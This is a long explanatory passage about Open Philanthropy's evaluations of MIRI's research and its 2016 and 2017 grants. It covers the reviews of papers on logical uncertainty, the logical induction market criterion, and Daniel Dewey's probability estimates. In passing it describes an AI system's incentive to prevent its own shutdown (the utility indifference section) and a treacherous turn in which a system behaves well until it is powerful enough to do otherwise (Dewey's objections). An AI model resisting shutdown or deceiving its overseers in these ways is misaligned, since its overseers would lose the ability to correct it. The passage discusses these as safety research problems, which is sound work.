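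Soares expected the technical advisers to rate the papers higher as progress on MIRI's own agenda than as a way to reduce AI risk. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 45 percent chance of being rated "good" on progress and a 20 percent chance on reducing risk. For the reflection paper, he gave 50 and 15 percent. The published reviews of the reflection paper show this difference. One adviser called it a meaningful step forward on its problem but doubted that the problem would matter in practice. But the advisers who reviewed Garrabrant's two papers thought the papers made little progress even if the problem was real. Both advisers were also unsure why MIRI considered logical uncertainty important for safety, as Soares had predicted.

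### Why MIRI expected reviewers to miss its progress

Yudkowsky had set out a general argument in an email that MIRI shared with Open Philanthropy before the reviews. His example was an off switch for an AI system. A system that pursues some goal usually has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. One proposed solution, utility indifference, is to design the system's goals so that it gains nothing by either preventing or causing its own shutdown.

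Yudkowsky thought the first step was to move from the joke to recognizing utility indifference as an unsolved problem. Researchers could then look for a solution that assumes unlimited computing power, and much later for one that works with real machine learning. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had noticed that Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for utility indifference did not work, but Yudkowsky still considered it a lot of progress. A student who knew why it failed would at least not build a dangerous system without having thought about the problem.

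On this view, difficult mathematics is a poor sign of progress. Yudkowsky wrote that where MIRI's current solution to a problem looks hard, MIRI is "flailing around" and using complicated results to understand a confusing subject slightly better. He expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have simple cores, which would take about three paragraphs to explain. A reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for five years would think that anyone could have come up with the techniques. He compared this to computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models, which represent what causes what. The basic idea is simple, though Pearl proved many complicated things about it.

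This is a good reason not to judge the papers by how long a graduate student would need to reproduce them. It also counts against the reflection paper, which the reviewers liked best and admired partly for its difficulty. But an idea can look obvious either because it is trivial or because it is deep and somebody has finally stated it well, and Yudkowsky's argument gives a reviewer no way to tell which.

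The reviews also considered the value of MIRI's work, not only its difficulty. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* wrote that its value would have to come from conceptual insight, looked for some, and was not optimistic. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford mathematician who was donating to MIRI that year, at first thought Open Philanthropy had concentrated on how impressive the theorems were. He was more interested in whether MIRI was building a useful theory. Steinhardt, one of the technical advisers, replied by quoting external reviewers who had asked whether MIRI's definitions were the right ones. He argued that nobody can judge a definition apart from the theory it makes possible. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the reviews had dealt with theory-building. He thought the remaining difference was that he gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt when it failed to explain why its work was valuable,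 and Open Philanthropy did not.

Soares had written in his forecasts that the paper on delays was exciting mostly in combination with *Inductive Coherence*. He thought that Scott Aaronson, a prominent theoretical computer scientist, or someone of similar ability would probably be at least a little excited by the two together. He also gave a 70 percent chance that Christiano would consider the pair legitimate progress on logical uncertainty, which no public review confirms or rules out.

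After the reviews, Soares added that the reviewers had mostly judged how hard it was to turn each of Garrabrant's ideas into an algorithm. He thought this was reasonable, because it is much harder to tell afterwards how difficult an idea was to come up with. He had made the point about the pair before he saw any reviews, so he did not invent it to explain them.

### How much a bad review could show

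Open Philanthropy reported a stronger form of MIRI's prediction, that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is right, unimpressed reviews are only weak evidence that MIRI had not made progress. Suppose someone initially sees a 50 percent chance that MIRI has made real progress, and expects unimpressed reviews 80 percent of the time if it has and 90 percent of the time if it hasn't. After such reviews, the probability of progress is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or about 47 percent. But if real progress would leave reviewers unimpressed only half the time, the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36 percent.

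The argument therefore depends on how differently reviewers would react to good and bad research. Soares believed that MIRI had made progress, so his forecasts were roughly the chances of each kind of review if he was right. They don't give the difference because he made no forecasts for the case in which he was wrong.

By the same reasoning, a good review can count for more than a bad one. With the first set of numbers, reviewers are impressed 20 percent of the time if there is progress and 10 percent of the time if there isn't, so an impressed reviewer raises the probability of progress from 50 to about 67 percent. MIRI could give little weight to bad reviews and a lot to a good one without being inconsistent, provided it really expected good reviews to be rare.

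However, none of this is evidence that MIRI had made progress. A group whose research was worthless could also have correctly predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed. If outside reviews can't detect MIRI's progress, belief in that progress rests on the judgment of MIRI's researchers and the few people who had talked with them at length. Soares admitted it was very hard to convey the reasons behind "inchoate mathematical intuitions". He hoped outsiders would find these intuitions easier to judge once MIRI had a longer record of solving problems or failing to. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the reviews, beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other safety researchers.

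Those conversations were a better test of MIRI's position, because the reviewers had lacked such discussion. Dewey had worked with MIRI before and spent about 100 hours on its agenda, but Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced. Soares was surprised by how far apart he and Dewey still were, and blamed himself. Dewey had asked what would go wrong with an AI system if its makers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer directly, when he should have explained that MIRI doesn't usually choose its problems by working back from particular failures. A summary Dewey wrote halfway through revealed many misunderstandings, and Soares thought he should have asked Dewey much earlier to explain MIRI's ideas back to him.

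Soares's explanation is plausible, and Cotton-Barratt had a similar experience. He had thought decision theory was mostly irrelevant to AI safety, and MIRI's staff repeatedly failed to change his mind before succeeding more than a year later. But he was already sympathetic to MIRI. It is hard to know how many hours with a well-informed listener would be enough to count against MIRI's case if 100 were too few.

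### The choice of papers

MIRI and its critics also disagreed about whether the reviewers had seen the right work. Open Philanthropy left out *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, a paper by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein that appeared at a leading AI conference in 2016. It is about players who learn to predict each other. A player can learn an opponent's strategy from experience if it initially gives that strategy some probability, however small, called the "grain of truth". The problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best responses of players who expect their opponents to use strategies from that set. For instance, if players consider only opponents simpler than themselves, two equally sophisticated players will not consider each other. The solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs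 that can consult the same device.

Soares had put the chance that an external reviewer would call this paper good at 40 percent or more, well above his figure for any of the others. He later wrote that Open Philanthropy had left it out because it didn't meet other criteria, which he did not name. Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid work connected with Christiano, who had co-written an earlier paper on reflective oracles. That is a likely reason, and a fair one, though it removed the paper most likely to impress academics. Even by Soares's estimate, a reviewer might well not have called the paper good, and better mathematics would not have answered the advisers' doubts about whether agent foundations mattered for safety.

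According to Soares, Beckstead had asked for MIRI's most important results, and Open Philanthropy then used the papers in an external review for which they weren't suited. Soares had meant his low forecasts as a warning that these papers provided little evidence about MIRI's technical ability. He thought Open Philanthropy had taken him to mean only that the external reviews would provide little evidence, and had kept giving weight to the advisers' reviews. He called this an honest miscommunication.

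### Gregory Lewis's criticism and the bet

Gregory Lewis, who had thought the comparison with a graduate student unfair, made the most detailed public criticism of MIRI's defence. The finding that the research was unimpressive worried him more than the doubts about its relevance. He saw value in people trying different approaches because AI risk is hard to understand, but he didn't think this justified supporting weak work. He also found little other evidence of quality, such as publications, collaborations or interest from industry, for an organisation with MIRI's budget.

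Lewis found it hard to believe that experts needed so much explanation before they could see the value of MIRI's work. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI, and he struggled to imagine a fairer hearing. He wrote that blaming the result on a lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He was also surprised that MIRI had submitted papers it knew were technically unimpressive, even though the quality of its research was a well-known concern. He would have sent the work academics were likely to rate highest.

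Soares answered that MIRI had published only ten papers directly related to its research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016, so there were few to choose from. He said that to impress reviewers, he might have replaced Garrabrant's two papers with the one on the grain of truth and one by Andrew Critch about cooperation between programs. He suggested that MIRI might be unusually hard to understand because its staff had been thinking about these problems for over a decade and deliberately chose topics that universities and companies would neglect. He also pointed out that MIRI had helped to identify the alignment problem before most researchers took it seriously, and argued that the same unusual way of thinking might produce more insights.

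Lewis replied that such insights are of little use to anyone else until they lead to good papers or the respect of other researchers. Soares accepted that this was reasonable, and thought risk-averse donors were right to wait for clearer successes. By then they disagreed more about how much to trust MIRI's intuitions in the meantime than about the reviews.

Lewis bet Carl Shulman, another participant in the effective altruism movement, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not rate its research more favorably. The winner would choose a charity to receive the money. Lewis lost in 2017, when Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explained that the funder had raised its opinion of MIRI's technical output after a machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of the logical induction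 paper. Shulman gave the $1,000 to MIRI, and Lewis conceded that it was doing better than he had thought.

The bet was about Open Philanthropy's opinion, which had started so low that a modest improvement would have settled the bet. The new review is better evidence for Soares's claim that Garrabrant's two papers were valuable for what they led to. It also shows that an outside expert could be impressed by MIRI's work on logical uncertainty once one paper brought the pieces together.

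## The reasons Open Philanthropy gave for the grants of 2016 and 2017

In its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy ruled out a large grant to MIRI but not a small one. Soares had said that with a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would spend no more time on fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. MIRI expected $1.6–2 million from other donors in 2016, so about $1.5 million more a year would have brought its budget into that range. Open Philanthropy considered giving that much, probably for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations.

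### The size of the 2016 grant

Open Philanthropy then had difficulty choosing a smaller figure. It thought one could make a case for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It settled on $500,000 because it felt this amount would most accurately signal its view that MIRI had substantial value but hadn't earned full funding. The sum was similar to what it expected to recommend for good academic researchers in the field, though not for the very best. Open Philanthropy added that it did not consider MIRI's research alone as valuable as that of these academics, but that MIRI's other contributions made up much of the difference.

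A funder interested only in direct results would have asked how much good the next dollar would do at MIRI compared with elsewhere. MIRI was not short of money, with reserves of $2.4–2.6 million, more than a year's spending. But Open Philanthropy also had to think about other donors. It explained the grant at length because it expected them to want a frank assessment. They could easily have taken $1.5 million a year as an endorsement of research that Open Philanthropy's experts had found unimpressive.

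Donors may have reacted to the grant in a different way. Soares reported below MIRI's October 2016 fundraising post that the campaign had raised about $384,000 with four days to go, perhaps 35 to 60 percent of what past campaigns would suggest. He said he would be concerned if donors were leaving Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI, or had taken the grant as a hint to give less. Lewis speculated that the critical write-up had made some donors less enthusiastic. Neither had direct evidence of the donors' reasons.

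### The case for giving something

The first argument Open Philanthropy listed was that its assessment might be wrong. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and it was hard to find anyone clearly qualified to judge the results. Christiano's relative optimism might mean that he understood the problem better than the other advisers. If the research was more promising than it looked, a grant could do a lot of good, since traditional sources were unlikely to fund the research.

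The weakness of this argument is that it favors a group more the harder its work is to judge. Open Philanthropy dealt with this by writing that it would probably stop renewing its support for MIRI in two to three years if the case for the research was no stronger. It expected MIRI to have more chances to make that case as interest in the field grew.

Other reasons would have applied even if agent foundations produced no useful results. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI would add to the number of technical people who think carefully about AI safety, generally without taking them away from places where they could do more good, such as the leading AI companies. MIRI's researchers also considered catastrophic accidents more likely than the rest of the field did, and were more pessimistic about finding safety measures that would work in general. Open Philanthropy wanted some people to concentrate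 on how the standard approaches could fail, and thought MIRI might be especially well suited to this.

Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI credit for its past work. It knew of detailed public writing by MIRI on the alignment problem dating from as early as 2001, and the advisers and the staff who made the decision generally agreed that MIRI should get some money for this. MIRI had also helped other people and projects get started. Two of them, the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented school students, later received grants from Open Philanthropy.

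A grant can't pay for good that MIRI would have done anyway, but Open Philanthropy also predicted from this record that MIRI, having been useful in ways that were hard to foresee, would probably be useful in such ways again. The prediction is weaker than the record because most of the early achievements came from writing, persuading and organising, and MIRI had given up much of that work in 2013 to do mathematics.

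Open Philanthropy also had some hope that MIRI's research would improve, because most of the research staff were fairly new and the machine learning agenda had only just begun. MIRI considered its unpublished result on logical induction more impressive than its earlier work, but Open Philanthropy reserved judgment until it could study a finished paper. Part of the $500,000 was compensation for staff time. GiveWell sometimes made "participation grants" to charities that had spent time on its evaluations, and MIRI's senior staff had put in several times as much effort as such charities usually do. Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more of their time. It wrote that this reason would not have justified the whole amount, but it did not say how much of the grant was for each reason.

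### Reservations and conditions

Open Philanthropy's main reservation was that the research it found unconvincing was MIRI's core work. It credited MIRI with making the alignment problem known, but thought MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways" and that this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to work on safety in case others associated them with MIRI. It believed unprofessional behavior by MIRI's staff had created similar risks, though it gave no examples.

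Open Philanthropy was also concerned that MIRI had little contact with universities and, except for its recent hire Jessica Taylor, almost no practical experience of machine learning. Its intuition was that safety research works best in close connection with the most advanced machine learning. That made the new agenda harder to assess. The agenda might produce work that Open Philanthropy would rate more highly, but in a field where many other researchers had more experience.

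Open Philanthropy saw a "strong chance" of renewing the grant after one year, partly because regular support would help MIRI plan. It expected to reassess more thoroughly after two years. To renew then, it would probably need at least one of three things: a stronger and more easily assessed case that agent foundations was relevant, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. The third condition was broad enough to allow a renewal even if the research looked no better, although Open Philanthropy had written elsewhere in the same document that this was unlikely.

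MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September as its largest so far. The grant and a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson would help MIRI double its research team again. Six days later, MIRI released the paper on logical induction.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* builds on an old argument about betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended ordinary probability theory by showing that if someone's probabilities break its rules, a bookmaker can offer that person a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which they lose money whatever happens. No reasoner with limited computing time can meet the standard of avoiding every Dutch book on mathematical statements, because a bookmaker can win by knowing one theorem that the reasoner doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues made the standard achievable by limiting the bookmaker's computing time as well.

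An imaginary stock market has a share for every mathematical statement. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 percent. Pₙ(φ) is the price of statement φ on day n. A separate program slowly proves theorems and publishes them. A trader is a strategy for deciding how many shares to buy or sell each day at the current prices. A trader is efficient if a program can work out its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

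Nobody knows yet which statements are true, so a trader's holdings have a range of possible values, one for each way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor.

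For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has never risked more than $50. From then on each share is certainly worth $1, so the trader makes 50 cents a day and exploits the market, because its total profit grows without limit. A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose shares in two statements cost 20 and 30 cents, and a new theorem establishes that at least one is true. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

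Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce prices that meet the criterion. The program goes through a list of all efficient traders, adding one more each day. For every whole number b, it gives trader number k a budget of b dollars and multiplies the trader's trades by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. It adds these trades together to form one combined trader, then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever statements are true.

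This stops every trader on the list from making unlimited profits. If one of them could, the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of those profits, while its other parts could together lose at most $2, the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b. The combined trader would then also make unlimited profits, which the program chose the prices to prevent.

Suitable prices exist only because the traders' trades must change smoothly as prices change. For example, the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" is true, and a share in it is worth $1, if the price is below 50 cents. Otherwise the statement is false and a share is worth nothing. If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would stop it from trading. A trader that has to move smoothly from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between, and the market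 can use that price. This lets a logical inductor have accurate beliefs about its own prices without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

### A distant digit of pi

The digits of pi show how the criterion leads to sensible probabilities. The example needs very distant digits, because by day n an efficient trader has time to compute the nth digit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore used the digit at position A(n), where A is a function that grows so fast that nobody could write out A(4). Let φₙ be the statement that this digit is a 7. Anyone can write φₙ down quickly, but computing the digit takes far too long.

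Suppose that a tenth of these digits are 7s, and that no efficient method can pick out a subset in which 7s are more or less common. Suppose also that the market always prices φₙ at 6 cents on day n. A trader who buys 1,000 of these shares pays $60 and eventually gets back about $100, for a profit of about $40. On 10,000 shares the profit is about $400. If the price were 15 cents, the trader could sell instead, taking in $150 per 1,000 shares and paying out about $100. In both cases the profits grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep either price. Its prices must satisfy

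Pₙ(φₙ) → 0.10 as n grows.

When a program finally computes one of the digits, the price of that statement moves to 0 or $1.

The trader also has to limit its risk, since a long run of unsettled shares could in principle all turn out worthless. It therefore never holds more than one share's worth of statements whose truth is still unknown. EvOp, the algorithm in Garrabrant's paper on delays, used nearly the same method.

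The criterion also makes prices consistent with the logical relations between statements. If exactly one of three statements must be true, their prices should add up to $1, and a trader can profit by buying all three when the total is lower or selling all three when it is higher. Prices must therefore come to satisfy the central condition of *Inductive Coherence*. This single criterion achieved both of the results that Garrabrant's earlier papers had achieved separately, as Soares had told Open Philanthropy it would.

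It did several others as well. The price of each statement must settle down, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. If nobody can ever prove or disprove a statement, its price stays away from both $0 and $1. If the price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. The trader could collect any number of shares this way without spending more than $1 in total, and each share might still be worth $1.

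Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have only two of these, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow. This is a good reply to the external reviewer who had seen no reason for the particular conditions in *Inductive Coherence*, because the new conditions all come from one simple idea about betting.

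The same reviewer's objections about time still apply. Someone could replace all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 with zeros and it would still meet the criterion, because one bad day can't produce unlimited profits. No program can calculate in general how long the price of a provable statement takes to come close to $1 and stay there. Such a program could also tell which statements are provable, by searching for either a proof or a price that was still too low after the calculated day. One of the two would always turn up. Logicians have long known that no program can do this for all statements about computer programs.

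Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm's running time "abysmal" and did not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compared it to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no computer can run but resembles many practical methods that combine the advice of several predictors. They hoped logical induction would similarly lead to useful methods. Logical induction also left other parts of agent foundations unsolved. For instance, it has no guaranteed way of reasoning about what would follow if something false were true, which a program needs to consider actions it will not take.

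### The grant of 2017

Open Philanthropy awarded the second grant in October 2017, about a year before its planned reassessment. The grant was $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate. This was less per year than the $1.5 million it had decided against in 2016, but the total commitment was larger, since that option would have cost $3 million over two years.

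Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. One was the favorable review of logical induction that had decided Lewis's bet. It did not name the reviewer, but wrote that the person was interested in AI safety and was rated as outstanding by at least one of its close advisers and by the machine learning community generally. Until then, it had found nobody who met these criteria to a similar extent and was as excited about MIRI's technical research.

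The other reason was that a large grant would now send a weaker signal. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had made few grants for AI safety, so a big one to MIRI would have stood out, but it had since made several more. The wish to send the right signal had determined the size of the first grant. Without that concern, the grant might have grown even if Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI had stayed the same, so the increase doesn't measure how far the review changed that opinion.

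Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research had changed only in part. On balance, its advisers' views and arguments still left it sceptical that MIRI's work was valuable, and Dewey published his own numerical estimate in the same year. But it now thought there was a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", considering how different it was from other safety research. Open Philanthropy would not usually have made such a large grant because of one review, but this one strengthened the earlier case for MIRI, which included the institute's careful thinking about AI risk, its unusual perspective and its shared values.

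Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget, and it set the new amount on that basis rather than to send a signal. MIRI said that $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend in 2018–2020, which implies a budget of $2.5 million a year. The increase depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than 50 percent of an organisation's costs, so that the organisation would stay independent and survive the loss of one funder. It was open to giving more if MIRI could spend more, the extra work seemed valuable enough, and other donors matched the increase.

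The rule left part of the judgment to those donors, since Open Philanthropy's money depended on theirs. Their judgment was a weak check if they were already committed to MIRI or trusted Open Philanthropy's opinion.

### How much one review should count

A single favorable review after several lukewarm ones could easily be luck. If an outstanding researcher has a 10 percent chance of praising MIRI's work even when it has no value, a funder who asks ten such researchers has a 65 percent chance of hearing praise from at least one. Open Philanthropy did not explain who had asked for the new review, or how many other people of similar standing had looked at logical induction. Its remark that it had previously found nobody comparable suggests that it had at least been paying attention to who liked MIRI's research.

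The reply is that a funder looking for rare successes doesn't need to believe that the research will probably work. Suppose the funder sees a 2 percent chance that the work will prove extremely valuable, and thinks an outstanding researcher has a 30 percent chance of praising it if so and a 10 percent chance if not. One favorable review then raises the probability to 0.02 × 0.3 / (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 6 percent. The funder should still expect the research to fail, but the expected value of a grant has almost tripled. On these assumptions, the funder can consistently remain sceptical and give much more money.

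If the reviewer was one of ten who read the same work independently, and the other nine were unimpressed, the probability falls from 2 percent to about 0.6 percent with the same numbers. The reviews of 2016 would lower it in the same way if they counted as earlier attempts to answer the same question, but for the most part they don't. The external reviewers had not seen logical induction, which was a much stronger result than those in the papers that led to it. The technical advisers' doubts are harder to set aside, because they were about whether this kind of research would help with safety at all.

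The new reviewer knew machine learning well and cared about safety, so they were in a good position to judge whether logical induction mattered for real AI systems, and they may have had an answer to those doubts. But Open Philanthropy, which had published nine of the reviews from 2016, did not publish this one, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer thought the result was useful for safety or only admired it as mathematics.

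Hits-based giving still provides some support for the decision, since under that approach Open Philanthropy was willing to bet against most experts but wary of betting against all of them. In 2016 MIRI's research had little expert support apart from the favorable review of the reflection paper and Christiano's relative optimism. One more admirer wouldn't change the average opinion much, but would make it less likely that Open Philanthropy was backing something no serious machine learning researcher believed in. Averaging the reviews would also favor projects that everyone finds fairly good over a project that one expert finds exceptional, and a funder of long shots hopes to find its successes among the second kind.

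Another point in favor of the grant is that MIRI's work differs from other safety research. Several projects based on current machine learning may fail for the same reason. A project built on other assumptions might still succeed, so it can be worth funding even if it is less likely to succeed than the others. But this argument applies to any unusual project, and Open Philanthropy did not publish a comparison with other unusual research it could have supported for $1.25 million a year.

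The argument justifies a larger grant better than it justifies a three-year one. Two or three more outside reviews of logical induction would have cost little compared with $3.75 million and shown whether other experts shared the first reviewer's enthusiasm. Open Philanthropy could also have renewed its support for one year and waited for the reassessment it had planned for 2018. Instead it committed money for about two years beyond that date, although it had not reported impressive results from the machine learning agenda and its advisers were still unconvinced that agent foundations was relevant.

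## A programme officer's estimate of whether MIRI's theory would prove useful

Daniel Dewey led Open Philanthropy's technical safety work. In July 2017, three months before the second grant, he posted his own opinion of highly reliable agent design on the EA Forum. The 2016 grant page had given only conclusions about the research, but *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) gave numerical estimates of the chance that it would help. Comments from colleagues, the technical advisers and MIRI had convinced Dewey that parts of his draft were very likely mistaken, though he could not tell which. He published it anyway because he thought an imperfect but clear statement would give outsiders something to correct.

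### The case for the research

Dewey had often asked MIRI's staff why they thought AI would probably cause a catastrophe without this kind of theory. Open Philanthropy had put more than 100 hours into writing down a detailed version, including conversations with MIRI and among its own staff and technical advisers, but the results did not persuade him or capture MIRI's views well. He therefore fell back on a simpler argument, in his and Karnofsky's words rather than MIRI's:

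1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people will be unable to intervene once some systems become capable enough.
2. Developers who have no satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes when they design one.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced system are likely to make it catastrophically misaligned.
4. Developers should therefore understand deeply what they are doing, starting with such an account.

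The appeal of this argument is that understanding might protect people from problems nobody has thought of, so it doesn't rely on AI going wrong in any particular way. Dewey compared it to the case for basic science, where people such as Maxwell, Einstein and Turing pursued a feeling that something lacked an explanation and found truths nobody could have predicted.

The programme officer agreed with much of MIRI's argument. He thought that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, mostly for the reasons MIRI gave, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also thought people should be very worried about any advanced system unless they had some description of its workings that gave them confidence in it. But he doubted that highly reliable agent design would provide that description.

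### Dewey's objections

Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix the faults of an AI system. The closest existing work was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, which predicts its environment by Solomonoff's method and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired them, but he had not seen anyone apply it to a real system.

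One reason he saw for this was that real systems could only approximate MIRI's ideal reasoners, and the approximations might lose the properties that made the ideals attractive. Another was that the theory might describe AI in the wrong terms. Someone could correctly describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor and still learn nothing about how the network might fail.

Dewey thought he would be most likely to change his mind if researchers tried the theory on existing systems. In the comments he suggested AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that plays the board game Go. The rules of Go determine who would win from any position with perfect play, but no computer can search all the continuations, so AlphaGo's estimates are a case of logical uncertainty. A good theory of logical uncertainty might help explain how such estimates go wrong.

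Dewey's next objection was that few AI researchers championed the work. He accepted that some of this indifference arose because MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. But the 2016 reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and a few had found some of the work impressive, which he would not have expected if they were reacting mainly to MIRI's style. AI researchers had also taken up other problems that MIRI had proposed, such as how a system can learn what people value.

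Dewey mentioned one good counterexample. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was an important advance in philosophy, although few philosophers championed it. A very small number, however, had studied it seriously and thought well of it. By October, Open Philanthropy knew of a comparable admirer of logical induction. Dewey had written that he did not know how many strong advocates it would take to change his mind.

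His last objection was that he saw a better alternative, which he called "learning to reason from humans" and took mainly from Christiano's writing. AI systems usually pick up their ways of reasoning as a by-product of training for something else, such as winning a game. Under Christiano's approach, people would train the reasoning directly, by rewarding steps that matched human demonstrations or that people approved of. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed.

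The imitation would not have to be perfect. Christiano argued that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to know they would disapprove of it killing the user. A system that was even roughly right about what people want would ask them what to do and avoid manipulating them. Dewey added that developers could train a system to notice unfamiliar situations and check with people before doing anything risky.

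A formal theory protects only against the problems that researchers notice and solve in advance, so Dewey expected learning from humans to cope better with surprises. If that approach turned out to need MIRI's theory, he thought failures in weaker systems would probably reveal this in time. He acknowledged an important exception, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. A system might behave well until it was powerful enough to do otherwise, so no early failure would give a warning.

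### The four percentages

Dewey gave two of his percentages in the text and two in section headings, where he put a question mark after each:

| Figure | The claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | The theory will apply to early advanced AI systems | That researchers complete the theory |
| 20% | The theory will significantly help researchers build aligned systems around the time anyone can build advanced AI | That the theory reaches "a high level of maturity" and researchers do relatively little other alignment work |
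| 75% | Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, is more promising | Nothing stated |
| 10% | The theory will significantly help, as in the 20% row | That the theory matures and researchers also do a reasonable amount of other alignment work |

Dewey considered the 10 percent the relevant figure for decisions. It is not the product of the other two. Dewey reached the 20 percent by combining his doubts about whether the theory would apply with its lack of advocates. The 25 percent already reflects those doubts, so multiplying the two would count them twice. Together, the two figures imply that if the theory did apply, it would have a 0.20 / 0.25 = 80 percent chance of helping significantly.

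The fall from 20 to 10 percent means that other research would make the theory unnecessary in about half the cases where it would otherwise help. One approach can be more promising than another without being enough by itself, so the 75 percent need not remove three quarters of those cases, which would leave 0.20 × 0.25 = 5 percent. Dewey also thought it possible, though unlikely, that learning from humans would need parts of MIRI's theory, such as logical uncertainty.

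The theory would also be more useful if the alternative, learning from humans, failed. Suppose that learning from humans has a 75 percent chance of working, and that the theory has a 5 percent chance of helping significantly if that approach works and a 25 percent chance if it fails. The overall chance that the theory helps significantly is then 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.10. Dewey did not give this breakdown, but it is one way his figures could be consistent.

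None of the four estimates is the probability that MIRI would succeed. The 20 and 10 percent estimates both assume a mature theory, and Dewey didn't estimate the chance of getting one. If that chance was 30 percent, the probability that a mature theory would both exist and help was 3 percent. The value of a grant depends on how much the extra money raises that probability, and the increase is smaller still.

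Dewey might have given a lower estimate if he had not respected MIRI's staff. He considered them thoughtful and dedicated, with a good record of thinking about the dangers of AI, and some of them were much more optimistic about the research than he was. He thought there was more than a 1 percent chance that their views were closer to the truth than his.

### How much support he favored

Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's theory did little to achieve this because it interested so few AI researchers. But other funders were likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's money would make more of a difference if the theory turned out to matter. MIRI could also expand with money alone, whereas other technical safety work usually took a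 lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time.

He concluded that the research should have enough support to keep producing evidence about its usefulness and to give other AI researchers a chance to come across it. MIRI's existing size seemed to him about right for this, and he was "ambivalent" about using Good Ventures' money to expand it. The October grant departed from this advice less than its size suggests, because it was based on a yearly budget only about a quarter larger than MIRI's 2016 spending.

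One reader argued in the comments that if a subject had a 10 percent chance of being essential to humanity's survival, everyone available should work on it. This overstates Dewey's estimate, which was a 10 percent chance of significant help from a theory that did not yet exist. Anyone who worked on it would also be unavailable for research that Dewey thought more promising. But the comment identifies a gap, because Dewey never explained why a 10 percent chance called for a research group of MIRI's size rather than one half or twice as big.

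### The replies

Soares thought Dewey had summarised MIRI's reasoning decently but wanted to change the third step. He was worried about decisions that seem minor early in a design and later make the system extremely hard to align. His example was the C programming language. In the early 1970s its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the length at the start, and the choice still causes security holes. He did not expect every small flaw to cause a disaster, or think anyone had to prove an AI system safe before running it. He thought a careful project with a serious flaw would most likely just fail, either because the system didn't work or because its developers could see that it was misaligned and didn't know how to fix it.

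On the lack of precedents, Soares conceded that AIXI had had limited influence, and said this was partly because it mostly combined ideas AI researchers already used. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Pearl provided better examples of useful theory. Machine learning researchers use Bayesian probability to justify their methods, and he hoped they would one day use a theory of logical uncertainty in the same way.

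This partly answers Dewey, since Bayesian ideas have helped people design better systems. But researchers use them as one tool among many, not as a complete account of how a system should reason. Dewey had already granted that logical uncertainty might inspire people as AIXI had, but he thought this was a much weaker case than the one MIRI was making.

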